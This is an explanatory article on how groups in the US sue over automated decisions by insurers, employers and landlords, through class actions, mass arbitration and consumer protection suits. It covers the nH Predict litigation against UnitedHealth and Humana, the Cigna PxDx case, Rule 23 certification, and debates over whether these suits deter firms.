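# Class Actions, Mass Arbitration and Consumer Protection Suits over Automated Decisions

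## How groups sue over automated decisions

Insurers, employers, landlords, lenders and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets medical care, a job, a home, a loan or a benefit. In the United States, people who lose out in these decisions sometimes sue as a group to recover money and to make the defendant change its practices. Lawyers, scholars and companies disagree about how often the suits change those practices.

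The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in a Wisconsin nursing home, shows what one person can do alone. She had a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Software from NaviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for insurers, estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Ross and Herman (2023) found medical notes from that month, June 2019, recording that her pain was off the scale and that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Their reporting for the health news site STAT is collected in *Finalist*, published by the Pulitzer Prizes. Walter spent her life savings on the care and then enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money. It took more than a year for a federal judge to call the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and find that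 it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

Walter had a Medicare Advantage plan, the private alternative to the federal health insurance that covers mainly people over 65. Medicare gives these patients a five-stage appeal. The patients now suing the insurer UnitedHealth over the same software list the stages in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024): the claim to the insurer, an appeal to an outside review body, a second review by that body, a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the Medicare Appeals Council. They argue that reviewers can do no more than restore one patient's benefits and cannot order an insurer to stop using the software. They add that only about 0.2% of people appeal a denial, but that figure comes from a study of insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, so it is a rough guide to Medicare patients. Whatever the rate, an appeal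 like Walter's repays one patient, late, and the insurer can treat the next patient the same way.

### The software and the firms behind it

An *automated decision system* is software that makes, scores or recommends a decision about a person. It may use fixed rules, statistical prediction or a language model. NaviHealth's nH Predict uses statistical prediction. It takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, finds similar people in a database of six million patients, and produces an expected length of stay and a discharge date.

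The organisation that uses such a system to decide about people is the *deployer*, and the company that builds or supplies it is the *vendor*. In Walter's case, Security Health Plan was the deployer and NaviHealth was the vendor. The two are not always separate. NaviHealth also managed nursing-home care for the insurer under contract, so its own staff reviewed patients. In 2020 UnitedHealth Group bought NaviHealth, which put vendor and deployer under one owner for UnitedHealth's members.

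The two sides often fight first over whether software decides or merely advises. A system that rejects a job application before any person has looked at it decides, while one that gives a reviewer a score advises, at least on paper. NaviHealth told STAT that its tool is "a guide" and plays no part in coverage determinations. Its spokesperson repeated the point in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, describing the predicted stays as "estimates only". But Walter's file shows that two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in a note asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The note doesn't show whether the director would have made that finding without the estimate, and the same uncertainty applies to any decision in which a person signs what a program has suggested.

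Whether software made a decision or only advised on it matters more under some laws than others. If an insurer's plan documents promised that physicians would make the decisions, the plaintiffs must show that software took the physicians' place, so the insurer has a real defence if the software only advised them. A discrimination claim can require less proof of the software's role. In a suit against Workday, which supplies hiring software, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rested on the theory that the software takes part in the decision, which the judge called broader than automatic rejection.

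Recent state rules also cover software that advises human decision-makers. California's employment regulations apply to any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). Colorado's new statute covers output that a firm uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. But its duties apply only where the tool "materially influence[s]" the outcome, and deployers have much room to dispute what that phrase means. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays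 it.

All these arguments depend on the *decision record*, which is what a firm keeps about how it reached a decision, including the inputs, scores, model version, stated reasons, any human review and test results. In Walter's case, the record included the medical director's note. California now requires employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

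### Four ways to sue together

In a *class action*, one or more *named plaintiffs* sue for themselves and everyone else in a defined group. The result binds the whole group, except members who have a right to opt out and do so. Class actions exist largely because many claims are too small to justify the cost of suing alone. Walter's insurer owed her some thousands of dollars, and a lawyer who had to pay experts to analyze a prediction model could spend that much in days. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), a primer for members of Congress, describes how pooling small claims makes them worth a lawyer's time, usually for a share of the recovery, and may also deter wrongdoing that nobody would otherwise take to court.

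A case becomes a class action only when a judge grants *certification*, the decision that it may proceed on behalf of the group. In federal court Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2021) governs this, and Rule 23(a) sets four conditions:

- The group must be too large for everyone to join the suit by name. More than 40 people is generally enough.
- Its members must share at least one question of law or fact, and the answer must move the whole case forward.
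- The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the group's claims.
- The named plaintiffs and their lawyers must represent the group fairly, without conflicts of interest.

The suit must then fit one of the types in Rule 23(b), two of which matter most here. Rule 23(b)(2) covers suits for court orders where the defendant has treated the whole group on the same grounds, so that one order would serve everyone, such as an order that an insurer stop ending coverage on a predicted date. Members of such a class have no automatic right to opt out. Suits for money usually proceed under Rule 23(b)(3), which is harder to satisfy. The shared questions must outweigh the individual ones, a class action must be better than the alternatives, and members must receive notice and a chance to opt out.

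For a class of nursing-home patients, the shared question might be whether the insurer used software in place of its physicians. The individual questions would include whether each patient was well enough to go home and what each one paid afterwards. If the individual questions would take up most of the trial, the judge can refuse to certify a class seeking money, or certify a class for the shared question alone. The May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Vance, 2026) lists a proposal that would change the test by letting courts ask whether something other than litigation would serve the class better. The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules is still studying the proposal, and some members worry about how large a project any reform of Rule 23 would become.

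Age discrimination and federal wage claims use a different procedure, the *collective action*, which covers only people who sign up. Someone who ignores the notice is left out and neither gains from a win nor loses from a defeat, whereas in a class action for money they would be included. The members must be "similarly situated", and the California court hearing the Workday case tests this twice. Early on, the judge looks mainly at whether the allegations of a common policy are plausible. If they are, the only consequence is that possible members receive a notice. After discovery, the employer can ask the judge to break up the group, and the judge then examines the evidence much more strictly. Some courts elsewhere in the country require more proof before any notice goes out.

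Plaintiffs in these suits often claim *disparate impact*, which is unlawful discrimination shown through a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. They have to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that the practice caused the disparity. The theory suits software well because a program has no intent to prove. Race and sex discrimination claims go through Rule 23 instead, so a single suit over a hiring tool can run under both procedures.

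Many people cannot use either procedure because they agreed to arbitration when they opened an account or took a job. Arbitration is a private hearing before a decision-maker whose ruling courts rarely overturn. The same contract usually contains a *class waiver*, a term giving up the right to sue or arbitrate as part of a group, and federal courts generally enforce it. Lawyers have responded with *mass arbitration*, filing hundreds or thousands of individual claims against one company at about the same time. Arbitration providers commonly charge the company a fee for each case, so the bill can become large before anyone hears evidence. That puts pressure on the company, but each claimant still has to prove a separate case, usually with less access to the company's files than a court would allow and with no public ruling.

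A *consumer protection suit* relies on laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and consumers, an association or a public official may bring one. When consumers sue, they often do so through a class action, with all the hurdles of Rule 23. A state attorney general needs no certification, and the arbitration clauses in consumers' contracts generally do not bind the state. On the other hand, the official chooses which cases to bring, and the people affected cannot insist. Colorado's new statute leaves them no choice in the matter: only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. (Europe, Britain and Australia have group procedures of their own.)

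### From complaint to settlement

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, a public document that sets out the facts the plaintiffs allege and the laws they believe the defendant broke. Plaintiffs usually know very little about the software when they file. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who gives Medicare patients free help, told STAT that she often finds the algorithm's report only after she has filed a legal complaint. The UnitedHealth patients drew much of their account of nH Predict from STAT's articles and pleaded other points "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what a client suspects but cannot yet prove. The named plaintiffs also lose privacy, because the complaint lists their falls, operations and unpaid bills.

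The defendant normally responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law offers any remedy for them, so plaintiffs learn little beyond how the defendant will argue, but they can lose much of their case. One ground for dismissal is lack of *standing*, the requirement that a plaintiff in federal court show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can repair. In a class action for damages, every member who receives money needs such an injury, so a patient whom the software scored but whose care the insurer paid for in full would probably recover nothing. Another ground is *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It removed several of the state-law claims in the UnitedHealth suit. A judge may also dismiss a suit because the plaintiffs have not finished their administrative appeals.

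The claims that survive dismissal set the limits of *discovery*, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents, data and testimony. Plaintiffs can now demand the firm's internal documents, put written questions to it and examine witnesses under oath. Under the test set out in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) in the UnitedHealth suit, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, must not be privileged, and must be worth the burden of producing it given what is at stake. Suing as a group lets plaintiffs see much more. The judge in that case allowed discovery on the claims of the whole proposed class as well as those of the named patients, whereas a patient who appeals alone argues about one file.

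Plaintiffs cannot get some of the most interesting documents because of *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a firm cannot withhold a denial rate just because it told its lawyer the figure. Courts also often order plaintiffs to keep business secrets confidential, so what their lawyers learn may never reach the public.

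Rule 23 requires judges to decide on certification at "an early practicable time", but plaintiffs carry the burden of proof and the judge must examine their evidence rigorously, so the decision often comes after substantial discovery. Much of the case's value depends on that decision. If the judge refuses certification, the named plaintiffs may continue alone, but their individual claims are rarely worth the cost. If the judge grants it, the defendant faces the whole class at once, and the Congressional Research Service notes a common complaint that companies then settle even weak claims to avoid the risk of a trial. Either side has 14 days to ask an appeals court to review the decision.

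Most class actions settle. Before approving a settlement, the judge must hold a hearing and find the terms fair, reasonable and adequate, which includes looking at how the money will reach people and how much the lawyers will get. This review matters because class lawyers, who typically earn nothing if they lose, may prefer a quick deal with a good fee to a deal that is better for their clients. Class members can also object. They have much less protection before the class is certified, because the named plaintiffs can settle their own claims without the court's approval and leave everyone else's unresolved. Vance's committee is considering whether to change that too. A class settlement normally ends the members' claims without a finding on whether the software broke the law.

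To get such a finding, the plaintiffs need a judgment. The judge can give one without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where the firm's employees and experts explain the system in open court. If the plaintiffs lose, the judgment binds every class member who did not opt out, including people who never read the notice.

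## Three views of whether these suits discipline firms

Most firms that use automated decision systems will never face a class action, so if these suits discipline firms in general, they do it mainly through fear of being sued. Lawyers call this *deterrence*. They distinguish *specific deterrence*, the effect on the firm that was sued (for example, when a court order ends a practice), from *general deterrence*, the effect on other firms that might face a suit.

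Supporters of group suits see them as *private enforcement*, in which lawyers police firms that public officials would never reach, in return for a share of the recovery. Business groups and defence lawyers answer that such lawyers choose cases for the fee and that firms pay whether or not they broke the law. These critics would send people with a grievance to individual arbitration or an internal appeal. A third group thinks any lawsuit comes too late, and would rather rely on rules, audits, regulators and a right to contest each decision. Many who write on the subject have clients or backers with money at stake.

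### The case for private enforcement

The idea goes back at least to 1941, when a law review article by Harry Kalven and Maurice Rosenfield called the class suit "a vehicle for paying lawyers handsomely to be the champions of semi-public rights". Gilles and Friedman took up their argument in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth* (2006). Gilles is a law professor, and Friedman has worked on both sides of class actions.

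The argument starts with how small the claims are. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote some of the leading opinions on class actions, remarked that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Klerman, in *Posner and Class Actions*, explains that without class actions nobody would bring such cases, and firms could go on causing small losses that add up to large ones. Simard, in *A View from Within the Fortune 500*, likewise writes that private enforcement collapses once suing costs more than it can recover.

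Software also makes small losses harder to notice. A patient who receives a denial letter has no way of learning that the same program turned down thousands of others on the same grounds. Public agencies miss many of these cases too. Gilles and Friedman quote Thomas Leary of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, as calling the FTC "a relatively small agency" that depends on private suits. They give the example of the credit-reporting law's rules on mailed offers of credit, where the FTC had filed briefs supporting plaintiffs but otherwise left enforcement to class action lawyers.

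Gilles and Friedman go further than most defenders of class actions. They argue that in small-claims suits, all that matters is that the firm bears the cost of the harm it caused, which economists call *internalising* the cost, and not whether class members get paid. They reason that most members barely care about a trifling sum, that anyone with a claim worth pursuing can opt out, and that class actions are bad at distributing small payments. So the critics' evidence that few members collect doesn't trouble them, provided the firm has paid, and they would accept a settlement that sends the money to charity. They also think a consumer has no right to sign a class waiver, because the threat of a class action protects other people as well.

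This reasoning suits some automated decisions better than others. Gilles and Friedman confine it to small claims and set aside many employment cases. Someone who has spent her life savings on nursing care, as Frances Walter did, is unlikely to agree that the insurer's money could just as well go to a charity.

Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, explains how the prospect of paying damages should change a firm's behaviour. He is a law professor at Vanderbilt, and an endowment of the American Association for Justice, the plaintiffs' lawyers' association, supported the publisher of his paper. If damages equal the harm, a rational company will avoid any practice that earns it less than the harm it does to others. If the practice earns more, the company can go ahead and compensate the people it hurt, and society still gains overall. A company that is unsure whether it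 would lose discounts the damages by the odds, so with an even chance of losing it counts half.

Critics doubt that companies behave this way, because the executives who approve a practice may have left by the time the company has to pay for it, and the money comes from shareholders. Fitzpatrick answers that companies can tie executives' pay to later results, for instance with stock options that vest over several years. He adds that the objection is too broad, since it implies that executives would ignore customer boycotts too.

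The critics also doubt that a company can foresee which practice will get it sued. On this point Fitzpatrick relies on Simard's survey of the chief lawyers of Fortune 500 companies. For some kinds of class action, they rated their ability to predict the suit as moderate or high over 90% of the time, but for suits based on a novel legal theory the figure was 25%. Only 49 lawyers replied, according to *Unstable Foundation* (2017), a critique of an earlier version of Fitzpatrick's argument. It was published by the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, the legal arm of the main US business lobby. The respondents were also judging with hindsight. The lower figure is probably the better guide for automated decisions, where many of the legal theories are new.

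Fitzpatrick also cites studies of what companies did. In the most instructive one, three economists compared the markup on white bread from 1965 to 1976 with the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division, treating a high markup as a sign of price fixing. Bigger budgets brought markups down only after 1972. The economists concluded that companies had begun to fear class actions for damages, which followed the government's cases and settled for almost ten times its fines. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform objects that such suits were uncommon without a prior criminal case, so the study doesn't show what class actions achieve by themselves. That is a fair point, but on this evidence private suits supplied most of the penalty for wrongdoing that officials had found. Outside price fixing, though, class action lawyers almost never have a conviction to build on.

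The other class action studies he cites concern securities fraud. In two of them, companies disclosed less to shareholders after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling shielded some foreign firms from American suits. This is decent evidence that the threat of a suit affects what companies disclose, but weaker evidence about how an insurer handles claims, partly because Congress passed a law in 1995 to screen out bad securities suits. The institute adds that companies may disclose more merely to protect themselves from unjustified suits. By contrast, one study found more disclosure in Canada, where securities law is less strict.

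### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose an insurer's software wrongly denies one million claims of $500 each, so the insurer keeps $500 million it owes. Suppose also that 0.2% of people contest the denial, the rate cited by patients suing UnitedHealth, and that all of them win. The insurer repays 2,000 people a total of $1 million and keeps $499 million. These appeals alone would remove the insurer's profit only if each one cost it $250,000, or 500 times the claim.

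A class action puts the whole $500 million at stake, but the insurer will discount that figure for the chance of winning and for delay. Its expected cost in today's money is:

chance of paying × amount paid × discount for delay

Wrongful denial is still profitable whenever this amount is less than the gain. Suppose the case takes five years and the insurer can earn 8% a year on its money, so each dollar it pays at the end costs it 68 cents today. The results below leave out legal fees.

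| Hypothetical outcome | Expected cost today | Expected profit from the denials |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people contest and all win | $1 million | $499 million |
| 20% chance of settling for 30% of the losses after five years | $20 million | $480 million |
| 50% chance of repaying everyone in full after five years | $170 million | $330 million |
| 50% chance of paying triple damages after five years | $510 million | a loss of $10 million |

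Assuming an even chance that the insurer must repay everyone in full favors the plaintiffs, because Gilles and Friedman themselves expect class actions to settle for significantly less than the full loss. The insurer still expects to keep about two thirds of the money. Even if it were certain to lose, it would come out $160 million ahead unless the court added interest. At even odds, damages would have to be about three times the loss to eliminate the expected profit. Antitrust plaintiffs such as those in the bread cases can get triple damages, but someone suing on an ordinary contract usually can't.

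The threat is stronger where the firm gains less from its mistakes, so if the odds of winning are similar, group suits should deter landlords from careless screening more easily than they deter insurers from denying claims. An insurer keeps the money it refuses to pay, while a landlord who wrongly turns away a good tenant saves only the cost of a more careful check. Suppose that landlords save $10 on each of a million applications by using careless screening software, and that the rejected applicants again lose $500 each. The landlords gain $10 million between them, which is less than the $20 million expected cost of even the weak suit in the table.

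A firm that loses may also be ordered to stop the practice. If the insurer expected to gain another $500 million every year, that order would cost it far more than repaying one year's claims. Gilles and Friedman therefore want judges to be suspicious when plaintiffs' lawyers drop their request for such an order and settle for money, from which the lawyers take their fee. Fitzpatrick found that almost a quarter of federal class settlements in a two-year period required the defendant to change its behaviour in some way. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform points out that most class actions never reach a class settlement, and puts the share of all suits that produce such a change at about 5%. That figure leaves out firms that quietly drop a practice once someone sues, and nobody has a good count of those.

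### The case against leaving it to class action lawyers

A large expected cost deters wrongdoing only if it falls more heavily on firms that break the law than on firms that obey it. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform argues, in a paper by the defence lawyer Andrew Pincus, that class actions do not meet this condition. According to Pincus, lawyers look for complaints that will survive a motion to dismiss and win certification, but neither step decides whether the accusation is true. Once a judge certifies the class, he argues, a trial could ruin the defendant, so it settles even if it would probably win. Companies then pass these settlements on to customers as a cost of doing business, and some useful products never appear because the extra cost makes them unprofitable.

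Settlement after certification is common. The Federalist Society, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers, cites a Federal Judicial Center study in which nearly 90% of certified cases settled. Posner had made the same argument as a judge in 1995, in *Rhone-Poulenc*. People with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products sued the manufacturers, and a trial judge certified a class on some of the issues. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 individual cases that had gone to judgment. Posner overturned the certification because he thought it would push them into settling a claim they would probably win. Three years later, largely because of his opinion, the federal rules began to let appeals courts review certification before a case ends.

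The 12 wins are weaker evidence than they look. Klerman describes the legal scholar Charles Silver's reply that defendants settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the rest, so their record at trial makes the plaintiffs' claims look worse than they are. Lawyers for the patients told Klerman that a number of cases had settled before the ruling. Posner's remark about the $30 claim also shows that he did not oppose class actions in principle. In National Review's *The Conservative Case for Class Actions Doesn't Pass the Smell Test* (2019), the Chamber's lawyers likewise deny that the Chamber opposes them in every case.

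The institute is right that deterrence depends on the difference between what guilty and innocent firms pay. Suppose the hypothetical insurer has a 50% chance of having to pay $500 million after five years if it wrongfully denies claims, and a 20% chance if it decides them properly. In present value, the expected costs are $170 million and $68 million, so obeying the law saves the insurer an expected $102 million. If the two chances were equal, it would save nothing, and the suits would work like a tax that it owed whether or not it obeyed the law.

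But the institute concludes that class actions cannot deter at all, which would require the two chances to be about equal. A high settlement rate doesn't show that they are. Gilles and Friedman reply that defendants fight hard, and that judges often dismiss suits, refuse certification or rule for the defendant before trial. The institute itself complains that about four in five class actions bring the class nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms pay however they behave. Nobody has measured whether the firms that avoid paying are the ones that behaved well.

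Suits can also deter too much, most easily where a statute sets a fixed sum for each violation. Suppose a tool saves an insurer $40 million and makes no more mistakes than the staff who did the work before. A law requires a notice to each customer, but its wording is unclear. The insurer does its best to comply, and nobody is worse off. If the statute allows $1,000 for each of a million customers, the insurer could owe $1 billion. Even a 10% chance of losing gives an expected cost of $100 million, more than the $40 million saved, so it is cheaper to give up a harmless and useful tool.

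Goldberg and Hansen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, describe a suit under an Illinois biometric data law over the fingerprint scans that the restaurant chain White Castle used at work. White Castle had 9,500 employees in the state and faced potential liability of $17 billion. They also recall that, after lawyers sued nail salons for using the same bottle of polish on several customers, Californians voted in 2004 to require private plaintiffs under the state's consumer law to have lost money or property.

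Goldberg and Hansen are lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies, and they wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. They fear the same kind of suit over AI. They argue that developers and deployers can't foresee every error, so states shouldn't give new rights to sue to people whom the software hasn't hurt. But they accept that people with real injuries should be able to sue under existing law, and cite the discrimination case against Workday as an example. Their main objection doesn't apply to a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay $500, because that patient has lost money, though they would still worry about lawyers settling the claim for too little.

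Critics of class actions also have to show that people can manage without them. Parasharami, a defence lawyer, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people can assert their rights effectively on their own. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Arbitration* describes arbitration as simple enough to use without a lawyer. The institute's *New Study* reports an analysis of more than 300,000 claims from 2014 to 2021, which found that people who went to arbitration won more often than those who sued, received larger sums and waited less. The institute works with a consulting firm on this research, and *Fairer, Faster, Better III* (Pham and Donovan, 2022) acknowledges the institute's financial support.

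Even if the comparison is sound, it covers only people who filed a claim. In the hypothetical example, all 2,000 people who contest the denial win, but the insurer still keeps $499 million. Schwartz, in *Mandatory Arbitration and Fairness*, recalls an older and blunter understanding of arbitration clauses as "do-it-yourself tort reform", a way for companies to reduce their own liability. Individual arbitration can discipline a firm only if a great many people use it. Yet the business lobby also objects when thousands file at once. In *The New Institute for Legal Reform*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce criticizes mass arbitrations that put quick settlements ahead of the merits.

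### The case for acting before the harm

Even a successful suit comes late. Walter waited more than a year for a ruling in her favour, and the class in the hypothetical example waits five years. Some suits also depend on luck. Without STAT's reporting, the UnitedHealth patients would have had far less to put in their complaint. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform argues, for its own purposes, that class action lawyers rarely uncover wrongdoing and prefer to follow government investigations after officials have done the research. If officials and journalists uncover most of the wrongdoing, there is a good argument for giving officials more power to investigate.

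Goldberg and Hansen explain why an agency may discipline firms better than private lawyers can. An agency can investigate before accusing anyone, while a private lawyer has to sue before seeing any of the firm's files. The agency can work out whether an error arose with the developer, the deployer or the person using the tool, then sign an agreement that corrects the problem and shows the rest of the industry what it expects. They cite the California attorney general's report that 75% of the companies that received a notice to fix a violation of the state's privacy law came into compliance.

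They only partly agree with people who want stricter rules, though. They would punish a firm only if it used AI maliciously and caused specific harm, which would excuse most statistical errors. Recent state laws go further, including California's record-keeping rule for employers and Colorado's new statute. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm that tracks these measures, reports that states were still adding rules on automated decisions in the first half of 2026. A record-keeping rule has the advantage of applying to every firm from the start, before anyone suspects a particular insurer.

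Someone still has to enforce the rules, and regulators face the same arithmetic as private lawyers. A firm that may correct a violation without penalty keeps whatever it gained before the notice arrived, unless the correction includes repaying people. In the hypothetical example, that could be the full $500 million. The 75% figure therefore shows that companies will comply when asked, but it doesn't measure how many were already complying.

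Large penalties can make up for rare enforcement. Colorado's maximum is $20,000 per violation. If each wrongful denial counted as a violation, a 2.5% chance of paying the maximum would cancel the profit from a $500 denial, before any discount for delay. But the Colorado law is mainly about transparency, so a wrong decision may not violate it, and an attorney general might never seek the maximum.

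A right to contest each decision would help the people who use it more than everyone else. If clearer notices and easier appeals raised the contest rate from 0.2% to 20%, and everyone who contested won, the insurer would repay $100 million and keep $400 million. The better arguments for such a right are that it gets money to people like Walter sooner and that a regulator would find it hard to overlook 200,000 successful appeals.

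Supporters of private suits don't trust agencies to act. Gilles and Friedman note that agencies often lack the resources to pursue claims and that political pressure may keep them from trying. According to Judicature's *The Conservative Case for Class Actions* (2020), Fitzpatrick has urged American conservatives to prefer class actions to regulation for policing companies because class actions are private and market-based. One answer is that rules set in advance and private suits can support each other. If the law makes a firm keep its decision records, plaintiffs can request them in discovery. The bread study also suggests that public investigation and private damages work well together.

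Legislatures have often kept private suits out of AI laws. Colorado lets only its attorney general enforce the new statute, and Goldberg and Hansen found in 2025 that state AI bills letting private people sue over discrimination had failed. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* lists laws in Washington and Oregon that do allow private suits, but they cover chatbots, not decisions about care, work or housing.

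### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, which evidence from actual cases could settle:

- **How often do people contest a decision, and would more do so if they knew that software had played a part?** If the rate stays anywhere near 0.2%, appeals and individual arbitration can't deter an insurer, however fair they are.
- **Who discovers the problem?** Private enforcement adds most where plaintiffs' lawyers find wrongdoing that nobody else has noticed. If they mainly follow journalists and agencies, they may still add to the penalty, but they won't reach firms that have stayed out of sight.
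- **Does one program give thousands of people the same case?** If judges refuse certification because each person's situation differs, the insurer in the example no longer faces a claim for $500 million. It faces a few individual claims.
- **How many people does a class waiver keep out of court, and can mass arbitration replace the threat of a class action?**
- **Do careful firms get out of these suits sooner or more cheaply than careless ones?** The critics' argument depends on the answer. It also affects whether a firm has any reason to test its software and keep good records, since records that might clear it could also help the plaintiffs.
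- **What do firms change?** Court files show what a defendant promised in a settlement. General deterrence would mean that its competitors changed too, without anyone suing them, and that is much harder to observe.

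## Health insurance suits: proving that an algorithm made the denial

UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, three of the largest health insurers in the United States, are defending class actions in which patients blame software for denied claims. All three say doctors make the decisions. The patients have trouble proving otherwise, because the insurers hold nearly all the evidence of how they reached each denial. The main rulings so far concern which legal claims the patients may bring and who may bring them.

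### What the patients say the software did

The UnitedHealth and Humana patients are suing over nH Predict, the NaviHealth program that predicted a 16.6-day stay for Frances Walter. They had all sought coverage for post-acute care, which is treatment after a serious illness or injury, often in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Their claims depend on how the insurers used the program's forecasts, because a forecast alone doesn't deny coverage.

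The patients allege that UnitedHealth required its employees to follow the forecasts or lose their jobs. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, cites internal NaviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, but the documents come from STAT's reporting. On a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to a reviewer's patients as a group, the reviewer could have let one patient stay well past the projection only if others left earlier than projected.

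UnitedHealth says its medical directors make the decisions, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In court, it also denied any use of nH Predict. That denial is hard to reconcile with NaviHealth's description of the tool as a guide, unless UnitedHealth meant only that it didn't use the tool to decide coverage. Humana made a narrower denial in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing about how the case should proceed. It denied using nH Predict "to make adverse coverage determinations" and said a physician applying Medicare's criteria made each denial. Both statements could be true even if the forecast determined which patients came up for review, and when.

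Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna accepts it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients allege that Cigna's doctors then sign denials for thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Potter cites their allegation that the doctors did so at about one claim a second. So the patients accept that a doctor signed each denial, but dispute whether signing at that speed counts as a review.

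Cigna calls the suit baseless. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company's statement that "only a small subset" of services go through PxDx. The statement became important later, when the judge asked whether the software had handled the plaintiffs' own claims.

### UnitedHealth and the promise of a physician

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. Two days later, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, Payerchin reported that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states.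 By April 2024 the patients were making seven claims, all under state law.

Medicare law put two obstacles in the way of the patients suing UnitedHealth. People who claim Medicare benefits must normally finish the official appeals before they sue, and none of these patients had. They argued that this rule did not apply because they were challenging how UnitedHealth made decisions, not the decisions themselves. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because their complaint was still about denied coverage.

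The judge then excused the patients from finishing their appeals before suing. Patients who lose coverage in the middle of treatment must pay for it themselves or go without while they appeal, and a later refund can't undo the injuries of those who went without. The appeals also looked futile if the allegations were true. The patients allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal and paid the few claims that neared the last stage, so nobody obtained the final decision needed to sue. UnitedHealth can still contest these allegations.

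Preemption was a bigger obstacle and defeated five of the seven claims. Until 2003, Medicare's standards for private plans displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with them. Congress then removed that limit, and the standards now override any state law on such plans apart from licensing and solvency rules. Tunheim therefore asked whether each claim would regulate something that Medicare already regulates. One of those that failed was for *unjust enrichment*, the claim that UnitedHealth had unfairly kept money. To decide it, he would have had to work out which treatments the company should have paid for, and federal law already covers that.

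The two surviving claims were for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract. UnitedHealth's *evidence of coverage*, the document that explains a plan to its members, stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care and didn't mention AI. A court doesn't need to interpret Medicare's rules to compare that sentence with what the company did, so federal law did not displace the claims. A lawyer for UnitedHealth soon asked for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification (Pappas, 2025), but the case has continued on those two claims.

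This makes the patients' task easier in one way, because they can win without proving that any of them needed more care. But a win would not establish that they did, and it might not protect later patients, because an insurer could remove the sentence about physicians from next year's documents. Medicare's rules on how insurers decide claims would still apply, though this suit doesn't enforce them.

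UnitedHealth proposed starting discovery with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians for the named plaintiffs, and going further only if their claims survived. The court refused in September 2025 because it expected delay, duplication and more disputes, according to Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The proposal would have saved money if the plaintiffs' nine files had shown independent medical decisions. But it would also have kept the patients from looking for a pattern across thousands of files, which may be the only way to see how the forecasts affected coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

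### Overpaid premiums and the filed-rate defence

The lawyers also had to work out what a broken promise about physicians had cost members. They argue, among other things, that members paid a *price premium*, meaning more for their plans than they would have paid had they known about the software. Alternatively, they seek compensation for UnitedHealth's failure to follow its coverage documents.

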